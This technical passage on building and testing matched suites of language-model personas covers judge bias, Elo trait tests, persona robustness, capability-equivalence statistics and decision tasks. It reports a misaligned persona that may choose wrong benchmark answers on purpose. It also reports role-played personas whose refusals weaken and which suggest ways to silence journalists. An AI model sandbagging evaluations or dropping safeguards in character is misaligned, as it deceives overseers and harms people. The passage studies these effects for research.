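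The judge should not be the model that wrote the training data. Maiya and colleagues used GLM 4.5 Air for both roles, and it rated the trained Llama's replies as more coherent than the prompted Llama's in 89% of comparisons. Because the trained Llama had learned to imitate GLM, this result may partly reflect the judge's bias towards its own style. The researchers acknowledge that model-based scoring may be biased and circular, and recommend human raters and additional judges. Krishna and colleagues also used GLM 4.5 Air as a judge, and left GLM chat models out of their study to avoid this bias.

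### Revealed preferences

A judge who scores agreeableness won't notice that training has also made a member pompous. Maiya and colleagues devised a test that covers about 150 traits at once:

1. A system prompt gives the model two random trait words, such as *pedantic* and *supportive*. It tells the model to adopt whichever it would most like to, without revealing its choice.
2. The model replies to a real user's message from a public collection.
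3. The judge reads the reply and decides which trait the model chose.
4. After 25,000 judgements, the researchers calculate an Elo score for each trait, as chess federations do for players.

In the standard Elo formula, a trait with score R₁ should beat one with score R₂ with probability

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

If *supportive* has a score of 1,200 and *pedantic* 1,000, the model should choose *supportive* about 76% of the time. When it does, *supportive* gains a few points and *pedantic* loses the same number. An unexpected choice moves the scores further. The 150 traits form 11,175 possible pairs. Each pair comes up only about twice, but each trait takes part in about 330 comparisons. The test therefore gives much more information about a trait's overall standing than about any single pair.

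The results matched the constitutions well. The flourishing and loving personas both moved Llama away from traits such as arrogance, but flourishing made it more concerned with ethics and less sycophantic, while loving made it gentler and more contemplative. The misaligned persona made it more argumentative and less remorseful. Some traits had to fall because one trait's gain in Elo is another's loss, but they didn't have to be the opposites of the intended persona.

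Maiya and colleagues also measured whether Llama, Qwen and Gemma ranked the traits in a similar order. The average rank correlation between the three, where 1 means an identical order, rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the loving constitution.

This is good evidence that the same constitution produces similar personas in different models, though the rise has other possible causes. Training spread the Elo scores further apart, and widely spaced scores are easier to rank reliably, which by itself raises the correlation. All three models also imitated the same teacher, GLM, so they may have picked up its preferences along with the persona. A control member for each model would show how much of the rise came from imitating GLM. Models can also be alike without sharing a constitution. Krishna and colleagues ran a similar test on nine models from different developers and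 found an average correlation of 0.76.

In a matched suite, the most useful comparison is between each member's Elo scores and the control's. An agreeable member should score higher than the control on words close to agreeableness, lower on their opposites, and about the same on the rest.

### Prompts meant to break the persona

A persona may pass all these checks and still disappear when a user tells the model to drop it. Maiya and colleagues tested this with 500 prompts outside the training data. They added an instruction to each prompt, such as to "ignore any notions of role-play" and answer as its real self. The instruction had eight different wordings. They then used a small classifier to predict which of the 11 personas had produced each reply.

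Personas built with system prompts often reverted to the usual helpful assistant. Steered personas held up much better on Llama and Gemma but poorly on Qwen. Trained personas did best on average, and models that went through both training stages did better than those trained with distillation alone.

In a second test, the unmodified starting model wrote the first answer in a conversation, the user said "Tell me more", and the trained member continued. The first answer was in the ordinary assistant's voice but appeared to be the member's own. The classifier's F1 score, which penalises both missed and mistaken identifications, measures how well the persona persisted.

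| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Distillation and self-reflection | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

A builder who skips the second stage to keep the members better matched should therefore expect weaker personas in conversations that contain neutral text. Repeating the persona check at the end of any long task is worthwhile, because a member that began as agreeable may no longer be agreeable when it makes the decision the researchers are measuring.

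The classifier mostly recognises manner. A sarcastic member that keeps joking passes, even if its advice is exactly what the control would have given.

### Identity and conduct in Personascope

*Personascope* measures these separately. It gives each model 30 test items, most of them short prompts, and GPT-4.1 judges the replies against a written rubric. The results are combined into two scores from 0 to 1, though some items are recorded without counting towards either score.

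*Persona-adoption depth* combines five measures of identity: how often the model names itself as the character, denies being an AI, avoids admitting it is playing a part, stays in character under pressure, and puts the character ahead of the assistant. One item asks the model to step out of any character and say who it really is.

*Value drift* combines six measures of conduct. Two use harmful requests to measure whether the model refuses less often and whether it engages with them in character. A third measures whether refusals weaken over a nine-turn conversation. Two more use sets of questions about power and ethics, and the last tests whether the character claims knowledge it shouldn't have. For example, Voldemort writes some Python code and is then asked about the limits of his knowledge of the language.

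Berczi and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a Voldemort persona in four ways and collected 32 replies to each item. All four versions introduced themselves as Voldemort in nearly the same words. The last column of the table shows one reply from each version to a question about how a leader could silence critical journalists.

| Method | Depth | Value drift | Example reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 examples in the prompt | 0.48 | 0.09 | Refused |
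| Fine-tuning that takes effect only when the prompt has certain tags | 0.59 | 0.09 | Suggested restrictive laws and criminal charges |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.41 | Suggested finding compromising material |
| System prompt | 0.99 | 0.64 | Suggested turning the public against them |

So asking a member who it is reveals almost nothing about how it will behave. A single sample reply is not much more informative. In this example, the tagged version gave harmful advice but had the same low drift score as the version that refused.

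A Marie Curie persona took hold deeply but caused almost no value drift. Spiral, a self-reinforcing persona that a short prompt can bring out in GPT-4o, reached a depth of 0.81 but refused all 40 harmful requests. No version had high drift and low depth. Berczi and colleagues interpret this as evidence that behaviour doesn't change unless the model adopts the identity. But they tested only named characters, and a model might change its conduct without claiming a new name.

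This matters for a suite of traits, because an agreeable assistant has no persona name to claim. Value drift also counts only movement towards harm, so Curie's persona may have changed behaviour in other ways despite her low score. A builder could keep the general design but would need to replace the identity questions with questions whose answers are judged for the trait, and the harmful requests with choices that the trait might affect.

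### Why two studies disagree about prompts

In *Personascope*, a two-sentence system prompt made GPT-4.1 adopt a persona more deeply than fine-tuning did. But Maiya and colleagues found that system prompts were the most fragile method.

Model size may affect how well a prompted persona takes hold. Maiya and colleagues used models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and larger models may follow system prompts more faithfully. In *Personascope*, Llama 3.3 70B adopted the prompted persona deeply, scoring 0.96. However, the researchers fine-tuned only GPT-4.1, so they compared prompting with training on only one model. A model's earlier training matters too, since Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 0.35 with the same prompt.

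Maiya and colleagues also trained their members differently, on thousands of replies in character and then on the members' own reflections, while the fine-tuning in *Personascope* appears to have used harmless facts about the character. The *Personascope* system prompt instructed the model to speak in Voldemort's voice and to answer all later questions in character, but the fine-tuned versions had to infer this. When the prompt gave only the character's name, value drift was 0.18, below the fine-tuned version's 0.41, but depth was still 0.85. The extra instruction therefore explains the difference in conduct better than the difference in identity.

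The tests also differ. Maiya and colleagues looked for the persona in answers to everyday questions, while *Personascope* mostly asked the model about itself. But the difference is smaller than it might seem, because both included attempts to end the role-play. If depth is a simple average of its five parts, a score of 0.99 means the prompted Voldemort almost always resisted those attempts.

Small samples probably don't explain the gap of 0.27 between the prompt and the fine-tune. With 32 replies, a rate of 0.72 on a single item has a standard error of about 0.08, and the same pattern appeared with a Stalin persona. But the standard error doesn't include variation between training runs, and each fine-tuned persona seems to come from a single run.

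The wording of the test items had a large effect in *Personascope*. When a leading question asked a fine-tuned model to step out of character and describe itself, 80% of replies showed signs of a separate character behind the role. With an open version of the question, none did. Another result fell from 0.94 to 0.55 when the wording changed. The published scores use the open versions, and the prompted Voldemort's depth score stayed high across four rewordings of the system prompt (0.91 to 0.99) and with a second judge. Wording could still explain part of the disagreement between the two studies, because neither used the other's questions.

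The most likely explanation is a combination of a larger model and a weaker form of training. Testing this would require giving a large model the same constitution in two ways, once in its system prompt and once through the full training recipe, and running both sets of tests on each version. Until someone does this, builders should run break-character tests on the models in their own suites instead of assuming that either method is more robust.

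### The cross-trait table

A persona that takes hold can also change traits it wasn't meant to change. When Han and colleagues prompted models to show strong self-regulation, the models also described themselves as less open and less agreeable. To find such side effects, the builder scores every member of the suite on every trait and records the results in a table with one row per member.

The next table is an invented example showing how far two adapters moved each trait on a judge's scale, compared with the control member.

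| Adapter | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High agreeableness | +0.2 | −0.4 | +0.6 | **+2.4** | −0.4 |
| High extraversion | +0.5 | −0.3 | **+1.2** | +0.3 | −0.1 |

*Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises tables like this with a measure called leakage, the average absolute movement of the other traits for each unit of change in the target trait. For the agreeableness adapter, the other four traits moved by an average of (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.4) / 4 = 0.4 points. Dividing by 2.4, the change in agreeableness, gives a leakage of 0.17. For the extraversion adapter, the average is 0.3 and the leakage is 0.25. So the agreeableness adapter moved the other traits further overall, but less for each point of change in its target trait.

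Some leakage may be part of the trait itself. In people, extraversion tends to go with openness, and agreeableness with conscientiousness, and *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* checks for these correlations in models. Feng and colleagues found that the internal patterns for *nervous* and *careless* were similar, possibly because texts about anxious people often mention lapses of attention. Leakage can also come from the judge, if a warm reply makes it rate everything else more favourably. Scoring each trait in a separate request should reduce this.

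A builder can partly correct leakage by combining adapters. Subtracting half of the extraversion adapter from the agreeable member should cancel the +0.6 in extraversion and reduce agreeableness only from 2.4 to 2.25. But the correction also changes the size of the member's pipeline effect, and the other traits may not change as the arithmetic predicts, so the builder has to measure the whole table again. When leakage is modest, it is simpler to keep the adapters as they are and report the table. If the agreeable member later takes more risks, readers can see that it had also become more extraverted.

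### Equalising strength

The agreeableness adapter moved its trait by 2.4 points and the extraversion adapter by 1.2. If the agreeable member then changes its decisions more often, agreeableness may matter more, or the member may simply have a stronger persona. Rescaling the adapters removes this ambiguity. If the response is linear, the right scale for each adapter is

scale = target shift / shift at a scale of 1

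With a target of 1.2 points, the agreeableness adapter needs a scale of 1.2 / 2.4 = 0.5, and the extraversion adapter needs a scale of 1. The builder then measures both again on new questions and adjusts the scales if the results still differ. Weakening the stronger adapter is safer than strengthening the weaker one, because large scales can damage other abilities. A member at half scale should have about half the pipeline effect, so this suite needs the control adapter at both 0.5 and 1.

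The second measurement is essential because the response is often nonlinear. Feng and colleagues steered a model towards each trait at several strengths. The table shows the judge's scores for four traits on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Trait | No steering | Strength 1 | Strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 |
| Nervous | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Self-interested | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |
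| Dependable | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |

At strength 2, the careless and nervous personas look equally strong, but at strength 1 their scores are 38 points apart. A straight line between the first and last scores would put carelessness at 49.5 at strength 1, but the measured score is 83.8. Measuring at four or five strengths and interpolating between the nearest two is more reliable than using one slope.

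The other two traits can't reach a shared target at these strengths. Self-interest gained only 13 points even at strength 2, which the researchers attribute to the model's safety training. Dependability had no room to rise. The builder could lower the target for the whole suite, but too low a target would leave every member with a weak persona. It may be better to drop such a trait, or to test the remaining members at several strengths and report how much behaviour changes for each point of the trait.

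Equal rises in score don't guarantee equal strength across traits. A 1.2-point rise may be obvious to a reader for extraversion but barely noticeable for agreeableness. The builder can instead show a judge one reply from the member and one from the control, and ask which is more extraverted or more agreeable. The builder then adjusts the scales until the judge picks the member's reply equally often for both traits, say 80% of the time.

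These measurements need enough replies to be precise. Suppose scores for individual replies have a standard deviation of 1 point. With 100 replies each from the member and the control, the standard error of the shift is √(1/100 + 1/100), or 0.14 points, so if the measured shift is 1.2, the true shift could plausibly be from about 0.9 to 1.5. With 24 replies each, the range would be about 0.6 to 1.8. The builder should decide in advance how close is close enough, then fix the scales before running any behaviour tests. Otherwise, the builder could keep adjusting them until the hoped-for effect appeared.

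Prompted members have no scale to adjust, but the builder can weaken a persona by changing "very agreeable" to "slightly agreeable" or by using fewer examples. These changes are coarse and unlikely to produce even steps in strength.

### Persona vectors as an adjustable dial

Steering allows finer adjustment of any model whose internal activity the builder can access. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automated way to find the pattern of activity to add. The builder supplies a trait and a short description, and the system generates prompts that bring out the trait and others that bring out its opposite. The *persona vector* is the difference between the model's average activity in its replies to the two sets of prompts, as in Handa and colleagues' steering. Feng and colleagues used this method with five pairs of system prompts and forty questions per trait, and kept half the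 questions to test the result.

In a suite, researchers can adjust a member's existing persona by adding a small multiple of the vector if the persona is slightly too weak, or subtracting one if it is too strong. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes the trait's expression as rising steadily with the size of the multiple, but the dependability scores show that this fails when a trait is near its maximum.

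Persona vectors can also measure a persona. The builder records how strongly the model's activity already points in the vector's direction, without adding the vector. Anthropic found that this measurement predicted the persona before the model had written any of its reply. It is a useful check on a judge's scores because the length and punctuation of the finished text can't affect it. It could still miss part of a trained persona, because the vector comes from prompted replies.

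Steering strengthens some traits more than others. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* steered Qwen3-8B at up to 2.5 times the basic strength. Nineteen general traits, such as sarcasm and optimism, rose by an average of 21 points on a 100-point scale. Nine traits of working agents, such as resourcefulness, rose by less than 4 points, because the model already showed them strongly.

Two dials can also interfere with each other. The same study steered the model on every pair of the 19 general traits at full strength. In 64 of the 171 pairs, both traits stayed strong, and in 67, one dominated. In the other 40, both fell by more than 20 points from the levels they had reached alone. All 40 combined two traits that the model did not already show strongly. Weaker settings may combine better, but for a member meant to be both sarcastic and sombre, the builder needs to check each trait after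 setting both dials.

The strength setting may not carry over to other prompts. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found directions in Llama 3.3 70B that could shift its answers to Big Five questions, but other text in the prompt easily overrode their effect. The builder should therefore equalise persona strength across the suite under the same system prompt and answer format that the behaviour tests will use.

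Steering only one member would add a difference in method, so the builder should steer every member. For the control, the builder can add a random vector of the same length as the others. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* had no such control, a limitation the researchers acknowledge, so its results can't fully separate the effect of a trait from the effect of disturbing the model's activity.

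## Checking that capabilities match

If a careless member of a suite chooses worse investments than the control member, it may be more willing to take risks, or it may have miscalculated the returns. A capability check helps to separate these explanations by giving every member the same tasks with correct answers and comparing the scores. Builders often conclude that the members match when they find no statistically significant difference.

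A non-significant difference on a small test doesn't show that two members of a suite are equally capable, because a small test can miss even a large difference. Suppose one member answers 40 of 50 questions correctly and another answers 35. The gap is 10 percentage points, but the p-value is about 0.25, so the difference is not significant even though the second member may be much worse.

### Setting a margin in advance

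In equivalence testing, the builder has to show that the members match. Before running the test, the builder chooses a margin, the largest difference that wouldn't matter. The members pass only if the whole confidence interval for their difference lies within that margin. A small test gives a wide interval, so the members fail instead of passing by default. Builders usually use a 90% interval, which is equivalent to running two tests at the 5% level, one to rule out a loss as large as the margin and one to rule out a gain as large.

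Liu and colleagues trained the Thinking member of their suite from Llama 3.2 3B. It scored 78.54% on 1,300 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school maths word problems, and the starting model scored 79.23%. The difference of 0.69 points has a p-value of 0.47, so it is not statistically significant by an ordinary test.

Both models answered the same problems, so only the problems that one got right and the other got wrong affect the comparison. If d is the share of such problems, Δ the difference in scores and n the number of problems, the standard error is

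SE = √[ (d − Δ²) / n ]

The published interval and p-value imply that about 125 answers changed, 67 from right to wrong and 58 from wrong to right. This gives d = 0.096 and a standard error of 0.86 points. The 90% interval is −0.69 ± 1.645 × 0.86, or about −2.1 to +0.7, so the member narrowly fails a 2-point margin but passes a 3-point one. Treating the two sets of answers as unrelated samples would nearly double the standard error, to 1.6 points, so builders should always save the result for each question, not only the total.

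Narrow margins need a lot of questions. For two members that really are equal, the number needed for an 80% chance of passing is about

n = 8.6 · d / margin²

with the margin written as a proportion. At the same rate of changed answers, a 2-point margin needs about 2,060 problems and a 1-point margin about 8,200. A suite that has to pass several tests needs more still. With three independent tests and an 80% chance of passing each, equal members would pass all three only about half the time.

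The margin should depend on the smallest behavioural effect the builder hopes to detect. A 2-point gap in arithmetic is unlikely to explain a 6-point effect, but it could explain most of a 3-point effect. This is only a rough guide, because members with equal scores can make different mistakes. In the GSM8K example, the net loss was 9 problems, but 125 answers changed. If the problems the Thinking member newly gets wrong resemble those in a later investment task, its choices could shift by more than 0.69 points. A control member would show how many answers change after any training at all.

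One training run per member, as in Liu and colleagues' work, is enough to show that these particular members match, because the behaviour tests will be run on those same members. A claim about Thinking personas in general would need several runs per member.

### Matching the starting model and matching each other

Besides GSM8K, Liu and colleagues used ARC-Easy, which has multiple-choice questions on school science, and BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions about a short passage. The table shows how many percentage points each Llama 3.2 3B score moved from the starting model's score.

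| Test | Thinking, trained | Feeling, trained | Thinking, prompted | Feeling, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | −0.55 | −0.15 | −3.70 | −5.65 |
| BoolQ | −2.25 | +1.65 | −0.80 | +0.20 |
| GSM8K | −0.69 | −0.85 | −1.54 | −1.85 |

Across the paper's four models, 22 of the 24 changes in the trained members were smaller than 1.2 points. This is a good result for a simple recipe, though the paper warns that small changes do not prove equivalence. If the published intervals are narrowed from 95% to 90%, those for 19 of the 24 differences fall within a 2-point margin, and 11 fall within a 1-point margin. The five that extend beyond the 2-point margin all involve the Llama models.

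Only one of those five, the Thinking member's loss on BoolQ, was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A loss can also be detectable but too small to matter. In a separate set of tests for losses only, the Feeling versions of Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B had each become slightly worse at one task, but both losses were 0.85 points, well within a 2-point margin.

These figures all compare a member with the starting model, but a suite that contrasts Thinking with Feeling also needs those two members to match each other. On BoolQ, the Llama 3.2 3B members moved in opposite directions and ended up 3.9 points apart, which is more than either one moved from the starting model. In the other 11 comparisons between trained Thinking and Feeling members, the gap was at most 1.3 points.

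The BoolQ gap may reflect a bias towards "yes" or "no" rather than a difference in reading ability. In a separate task about interpreting indirect replies, the Thinking member answered "no" more than twice as often as the starting model, while the Feeling member almost never did. A member that leans towards "no" will lose points on BoolQ if most of the correct answers are "yes", even if it understands every passage. Computing accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer is "yes" and those whose correct answer is "no", then averaging the two, would remove most of this effect.

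Persona prompts changed the scores more. They lowered ARC-Easy accuracy in all six cases that Liu and colleagues tested, by up to 5.65 points, and lowered Qwen2.5 7B's BoolQ accuracy by about 4 points. But the Thinking and Feeling prompts tended to lower accuracy by similar amounts. Qwen2.5 7B scored 82.05% on BoolQ with one and 82.25% with the other. Across the three models tested with both prompting and training, Thinking and Feeling scores differed by an average of about 0.5 points for prompted members and 1.0 for trained ones.

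So the prompted members were further from the starting model but closer to each other. Much of the loss may come from having any such instruction in front of the question, and testing a neutral prompt of the same length would show how much. The prompted members may be a reasonable choice here for comparing only the two poles, but the trained ones are better for comparing each pole with the starting model.

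### How scoring can hide a mismatch

The GSM8K comparison has a more serious problem. The trained Thinking and Feeling versions of Llama 3.2 3B score 78.5% and 78.4% in one of the paper's tables, but what appear to be the same two models score 35.0% and 13.1% in another.

The paper's appendix describes two scoring rules. For the first set of results, a reply counted as correct if any number in it matched the right answer. For the second, only the last number counted. Suppose a shop has 12 boxes of 8 pencils and sells 20, and the question is how many are left. The answer is 76, so the reply "76 of the 96 pencils are left" would be correct under the first rule but wrong under the second, because its last number is 96.

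| Reply | Any number matches | Last number matches |
|---|---|---|
| 12 × 8 = 96, and 96 − 20 = 76. | Correct | Correct |
| There are 76 left, which is enough for 3 classes of 25! | Correct | Wrong |
| 96 − 20 = 76, and taking off the 20 sold leaves 56. | Correct | Wrong |

The first rule is too lenient on the third reply, and the second is too strict on the friendly one. Both errors can depend on persona. A talkative member mentions more numbers, which gives it more chances to be marked correct under the first rule. It is also more likely to add a remark after the answer, which loses it points under the second.

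The effect of adding prompts supports this explanation. Under the strict rule, the Feeling member's score rose from 13.1% to 55.6% with a Thinking prompt and to 52.8% with a Feeling prompt. Both prompts told the model to follow the required output format exactly. That instruction probably made more replies end in the required format, since two opposite personas seem unlikely to both improve arithmetic by about 40 points.

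Something besides the scoring rule may have changed between the two runs, because the same two members' BoolQ scores also differ between the tables. The gap between the two members grows from 3.9 to 7.2 points, although scoring BoolQ doesn't involve extracting numbers. Until someone rescores the saved replies with one reliable rule, it is unclear whether these members are equally good at maths.

The Qwen models raise a different problem. In the first table, they score only 11% to 16% on GSM8K, while Llama 3.2 3B, which is no larger than either of them, scores 79%. The most likely cause is the scoring or the answer format. If a model solves 90% of the problems but the scoring program counts only one in six of its correct answers, its recorded score is 15%. If training then reduced its true ability to 80%, the recorded score would fall to 13.3%. The 10-point loss would appear as 1.7 points,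 which might be small enough to count as a match.

Some scoring errors are harmless. For 87 of the 2,000 ARC-Easy questions, the scoring program did not recognise the label of the correct option and marked every model wrong. The error lowers all the models' scores and slightly shrinks the differences between them, but doesn't favour any of them.

A builder can avoid most of these problems by asking for the answer on a final line in a fixed form, then counting how many of each member's replies lack that line. Scoring the replies under both a strict and a generous rule also helps. If the members match under only one rule, someone should read a sample of the replies that score differently under the two rules. As in the behaviour tests, the starting model's score should be somewhere in the middle of the range.

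### What happened to capabilities in other suites

Maiya and colleagues tested three of their eleven personas on five standard benchmarks and concluded that character training does not degrade capability, except in the misaligned persona. Their results for Qwen 2.5 7B, in per cent, show that this conclusion is too simple. TruthfulQA tests whether a model prefers true answers over common misconceptions, and WinoGrande tests whether it can work out which person or thing an ambiguous sentence refers to.

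| Qwen 2.5 7B | TruthfulQA | WinoGrande | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 54.7 | 59.5 | 74.1 |
| Flourishing | 47.9 | 70.2 | 74.2 |
| Loving | 47.4 | 70.0 | 74.4 |
| Misaligned | 35.6 | 67.2 | 73.5 |

The flourishing and loving personas both lost about 7 points on TruthfulQA and gained more than 10 on WinoGrande. The standard errors on these two tests are 1.1 to 1.4 points, so the changes are too large to be explained by the choice of questions. The training procedure probably caused them, since they are nearly the same for two different personas. The two personas still match each other closely, with scores within 2.5 points on all five tests for all three models.

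The published MMLU averages are too imprecise to establish that the models' capabilities match. Their standard errors are 3.1 to 3.6 points, so if the scores were independent, the 90% interval for a difference would extend nearly 8 points either way. Llama's flourishing member scored 3.3 points below the starting model, which is compatible with a serious loss of capability or with none. An analysis of the individual questions would give a narrower interval.

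Maiya and colleagues scored every benchmark by the probability the model gave to each option, without letting it write a reply. This prevents the formatting problems that affected GSM8K, but it also means the benchmarks never tested the models reasoning in character, as they would in most behaviour tests. A sarcastic model might know the answer but lose track of it while making jokes. The researchers call the evaluation an initial investigation and suggest adding programming, creative writing and tasks for agents.

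*Persona Cartography* tested its adapters on MMLU, GSM8K and TruthfulQA, and used a judge model to check that their writing stayed coherent. Individual adapters caused little loss of capability, and often none. For combined adapters, the limit on total scale described earlier is only a rough guide, so the builder still has to test them. The capability check also has to come after the builder equalises the personas' strength, because any change of scale can alter the result.

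Other abilities can change in opposite directions. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, took real requests in which users asked a chatbot to act as a professional, such as a cardiologist or a data scientist. They wrote each request with and without the role, and added the same formatting rules to both versions. One task was to write a brief emergency guideline on heart failure without using commas. A simulated user then continued each conversation for three to five turns.

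A program checked whether replies obeyed every rule. Adding the role reduced the share of fully compliant replies by 17 to 30 points in all eight models, including 20 points in GPT-5.4. Compliance fell more for rules about the reply's content than for rules about its outer structure. A judge model scored replies on the other measures using a checklist. Expert depth, such as attention to trade-offs and unusual cases, rose by 18 to 20 points in the four Qwen models and by 8 to 11 in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. It barely changed in Llama 3.3 70B or Claude Sonnet 4.6. Procedural quality, meaning that a plan or program was complete enough to use, rose in every model except Claude Sonnet 4.6.

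The loss in instruction-following is the firmer result, since it doesn't depend on a judge and adjusting for length barely changed it. The gains in depth and procedural quality also remained after the researchers adjusted for length and switched judges. On a sample of 100 pairs, the main judge agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another. Scores for factual correctness were less trustworthy, because the sign of the effect changed with the judge.

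A single capability score would hide most of the changes in individual abilities. The smallest Qwen model gained 19.8 points in expert depth and lost 24.5 in instruction-following, so an average of the two would show a loss of only about 2 points. A builder should set a separate margin for each ability that the behaviour tests require, usually including instruction-following, because a model that ignores "reply only with the letter" will lose answers in a multiple-choice test of judgement.

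The study compared a role with no role, and its personas were professions rather than traits. Two professions might lower instruction-following by the same amount, in which case they would still match each other. For a trait suite, the result is mainly a warning that exam questions may miss the abilities that personas affect most.

### Effort and ability

If a persona affects how hard a model tries, a test score may understate the model's ability. For example, a low score from the unprepared character in *Persona Cartography* could come from the model playing the character as described or from a real loss of ability.

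The misaligned persona trained by Maiya and colleagues is an example of this ambiguity. On Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 17 points lower than the starting model on ARC Challenge, a harder set of science questions, and 13.5 points lower on MMLU. Its training data included subtly wrong answers to factual questions, and the researchers suggest that the lower scores may be by design. Training could have damaged the model's ability to answer correctly, or it could have left that ability intact and taught the model to choose wrong answers.

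For Qwen, the second explanation fits better. The misaligned member lost 19 points on TruthfulQA but less than 1 on MMLU, and a general loss of knowledge would probably have lowered both. TruthfulQA includes attractive false answers, which a saboteur would look for. Llama's larger drop on MMLU could have either cause.

One way to separate effort from ability is to repeat the test with a neutral instruction, such as "This is an exam. Set aside your usual manner and answer as accurately as you can." If the careless member's score recovers, that model already had the ability. If it doesn't, the result is ambiguous, because a well-trained persona may persist despite the instruction. The other members need the same instruction, since it might raise their scores too.

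Giving each member several attempts at every problem helps distinguish random slips from an inability to solve some problems. Suppose two members both score 60%. The first makes random slips and has a 60% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, while the second always solves the same 60% of problems and never solves the rest. After five attempts, the first will have solved about 99% of the problems at least once (1 − 0.4⁵), and the second will still have solved 60%. If the careless member catches up with the control over several attempts, its lower score is probably due to slips.

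This works only when the model's replies vary, so the builder has to turn on random sampling. Liu and colleagues always took the most probable next token, which would tend to repeat the same answer. The method also suits open questions better than multiple choice, because a model guessing randomly among four options would be right at least once in five tries 76% of the time. It can't detect deliberate errors, since a member that answers wrongly on purpose may do so on every attempt.

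On problems that need several steps, reading the mistakes can help show whether a member of the suite has lost the method. A member that sets up the right calculation but copies a figure wrongly still has the method. One that multiplies where it should divide may have lost it, although a sufficiently careless character could make the same mistake.

For some personas, it may not be possible to separate personality cleanly from capability. A person who never checks their work will make more mistakes than someone equally clever who does, and most people would attribute those mistakes to carelessness. If an experimenter requires a careless member of the suite to score as well as a careful one, it can be careless only where that doesn't affect its score. Whether to remove the gap in scores depends on the question being studied. A company that wants to know how a careless-sounding assistant would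 perform should leave the gap in, while a researcher asking whether carelessness changes attitudes to risk should try to remove it.

### Closing a gap, and what it costs

The easiest remedy is to make the behaviour test depend less on the ability that differs. If members choose different investments because some of them calculate badly, the question can state each investment's expected return, so that they all choose between the same known returns. This makes the test less realistic, because working out the return is part of a real adviser's job, and the test no longer measures how character affects that part.

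A builder can also put a neutral instruction before the behaviour test itself, but this is riskier than using one in the capability check, because an instruction to concentrate and be accurate may suppress the persona as well as careless mistakes. The builder would have to repeat the persona check with the instruction in place.

If training caused the loss, mixing ordinary examples into the training data may prevent it. The builder could add maths problems, reading questions and formatting tasks, with answers written by the unmodified starting model. Every member, including the control, needs the same examples in the same proportion. The starting model's answers are in the default assistant's voice, so they also train members away from their personas. Rewriting the answers in character would avoid that, but it would bring back the risk that the careless member learns from careless solutions.

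Weakening the adapter is simpler and needs no more training, but it also weakens the persona. *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026) found a similar trade-off when steering Big Five traits through a model's internal features. Larger shifts expressed the trait more strongly until the model's general language performance began to degrade, and the best setting differed between traits. In a suite with equalised strengths, the builder would have to weaken every other member to match a fragile one.

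Statistical adjustment tries to remove the effect of a capability gap from the results without changing the models. Suppose a careless member chooses the worse investment in 40% of cases and the control does so in 30%. Among the cases where each did the arithmetic correctly, the rates are 33% and 30%, so adjustment reduces the effect from 10 percentage points to 3. The adjusted figure is closer to the effect of character if training damaged the member's arithmetic by accident. But if the member miscalculates because it is careless, the adjustment has removed 7 points of the effect under study.

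Ji and colleagues found the same problem in their data. Replies with a professional role contained more unsupported details, such as invented statistics, but this difference disappeared after adjusting for length. The researchers interpret the extra details as a consequence of longer answers, which the role encouraged. They did not conclude that roles are harmless, and users who receive the longer answers still receive the invented statistics.

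Adjustment can also introduce bias. The careless member probably gets the easier cases right, so the 33% and the 30% come from different sets of cases. Restricting the comparison to cases that both members calculated correctly makes the sets identical, but the result then applies only to easy cases. It is safest to report both the raw and adjusted effects and explain which one the research question is about.

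The last option is to drop the member. This keeps capability differences out of the remaining comparisons, but it can distort the suite. The personas most likely to fail a capability check are those that affect how a model works, such as careless, self-doubting or deceptive ones. If the builder removes them all, the remaining personas may differ mostly in manner, and character will seem to matter less than it does. The plan written before testing should therefore include the rule for dropping members, and the published results should include the scores of every member that failed.

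## Measuring judgement, choice and negotiation

Once the members of a suite have passed their persona and capability checks, researchers can compare them on tasks where character might matter. The closest example of the whole procedure is SPACE, the test framework that Liu and colleagues built around their Thinking and Feeling members. They found very large differences between members made from Llama models and, on most tasks, much smaller ones between those made from Qwen models. It is less certain that the trait itself caused these differences.

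### From questionnaire to decisions

Liu and colleagues checked the personas with 46 questions that each offer a Thinking answer and a Feeling answer. The unmodified Llama 3.2 3B chose the Feeling answer 29 times, the version trained for Feeling chose it 38 times, and the version trained for Thinking chose it 18 times. The shifts in the other three models were smaller. The Thinking version of Llama 3.1 8B chose 18 Feeling answers, two fewer than its starting model. Prompts had a far stronger effect than training. Qwen2.5 7B chose 44 Feeling answers with a Feeling prompt and 1 with a Thinking prompt, while its trained Feeling and Thinking versions chose 26 and 19.

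The capability scores stayed broadly stable, apart from the scoring problems described in the previous section. The researchers then compared the members on three levels of task:

- *Interpreting a situation.* In one task, the model reads an indirect reply and decides whether it means yes, no or yes on some condition, or is unclear. If someone invited to a party answers "I have an early flight", the likely meaning is no.
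- *Deciding alone.* The model chooses between lotteries, travel routes, or earlier and later payments. In another task, it picks one of two gambling machines after seeing one past result from machine A and three from machine B.
- *Deciding with others.* The model responds to a film recommendation, a travel proposal or a buyer's offer. Most of these tasks ask for one response to a fixed history. In one bargaining task, a program answers the model, which can make up to three choices.

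The table gives one result from each level. Each cell lists the percentages for the starting model, its Thinking member and its Feeling member, in that order.

| Model | Called a reply unclear | Chose the less-tried machine | Asked more about a recommended film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 23.9 / 2.7 / 72.4 | 74.3 / 84.2 / 31.3 | 21.0 / 5.9 / 74.8 |
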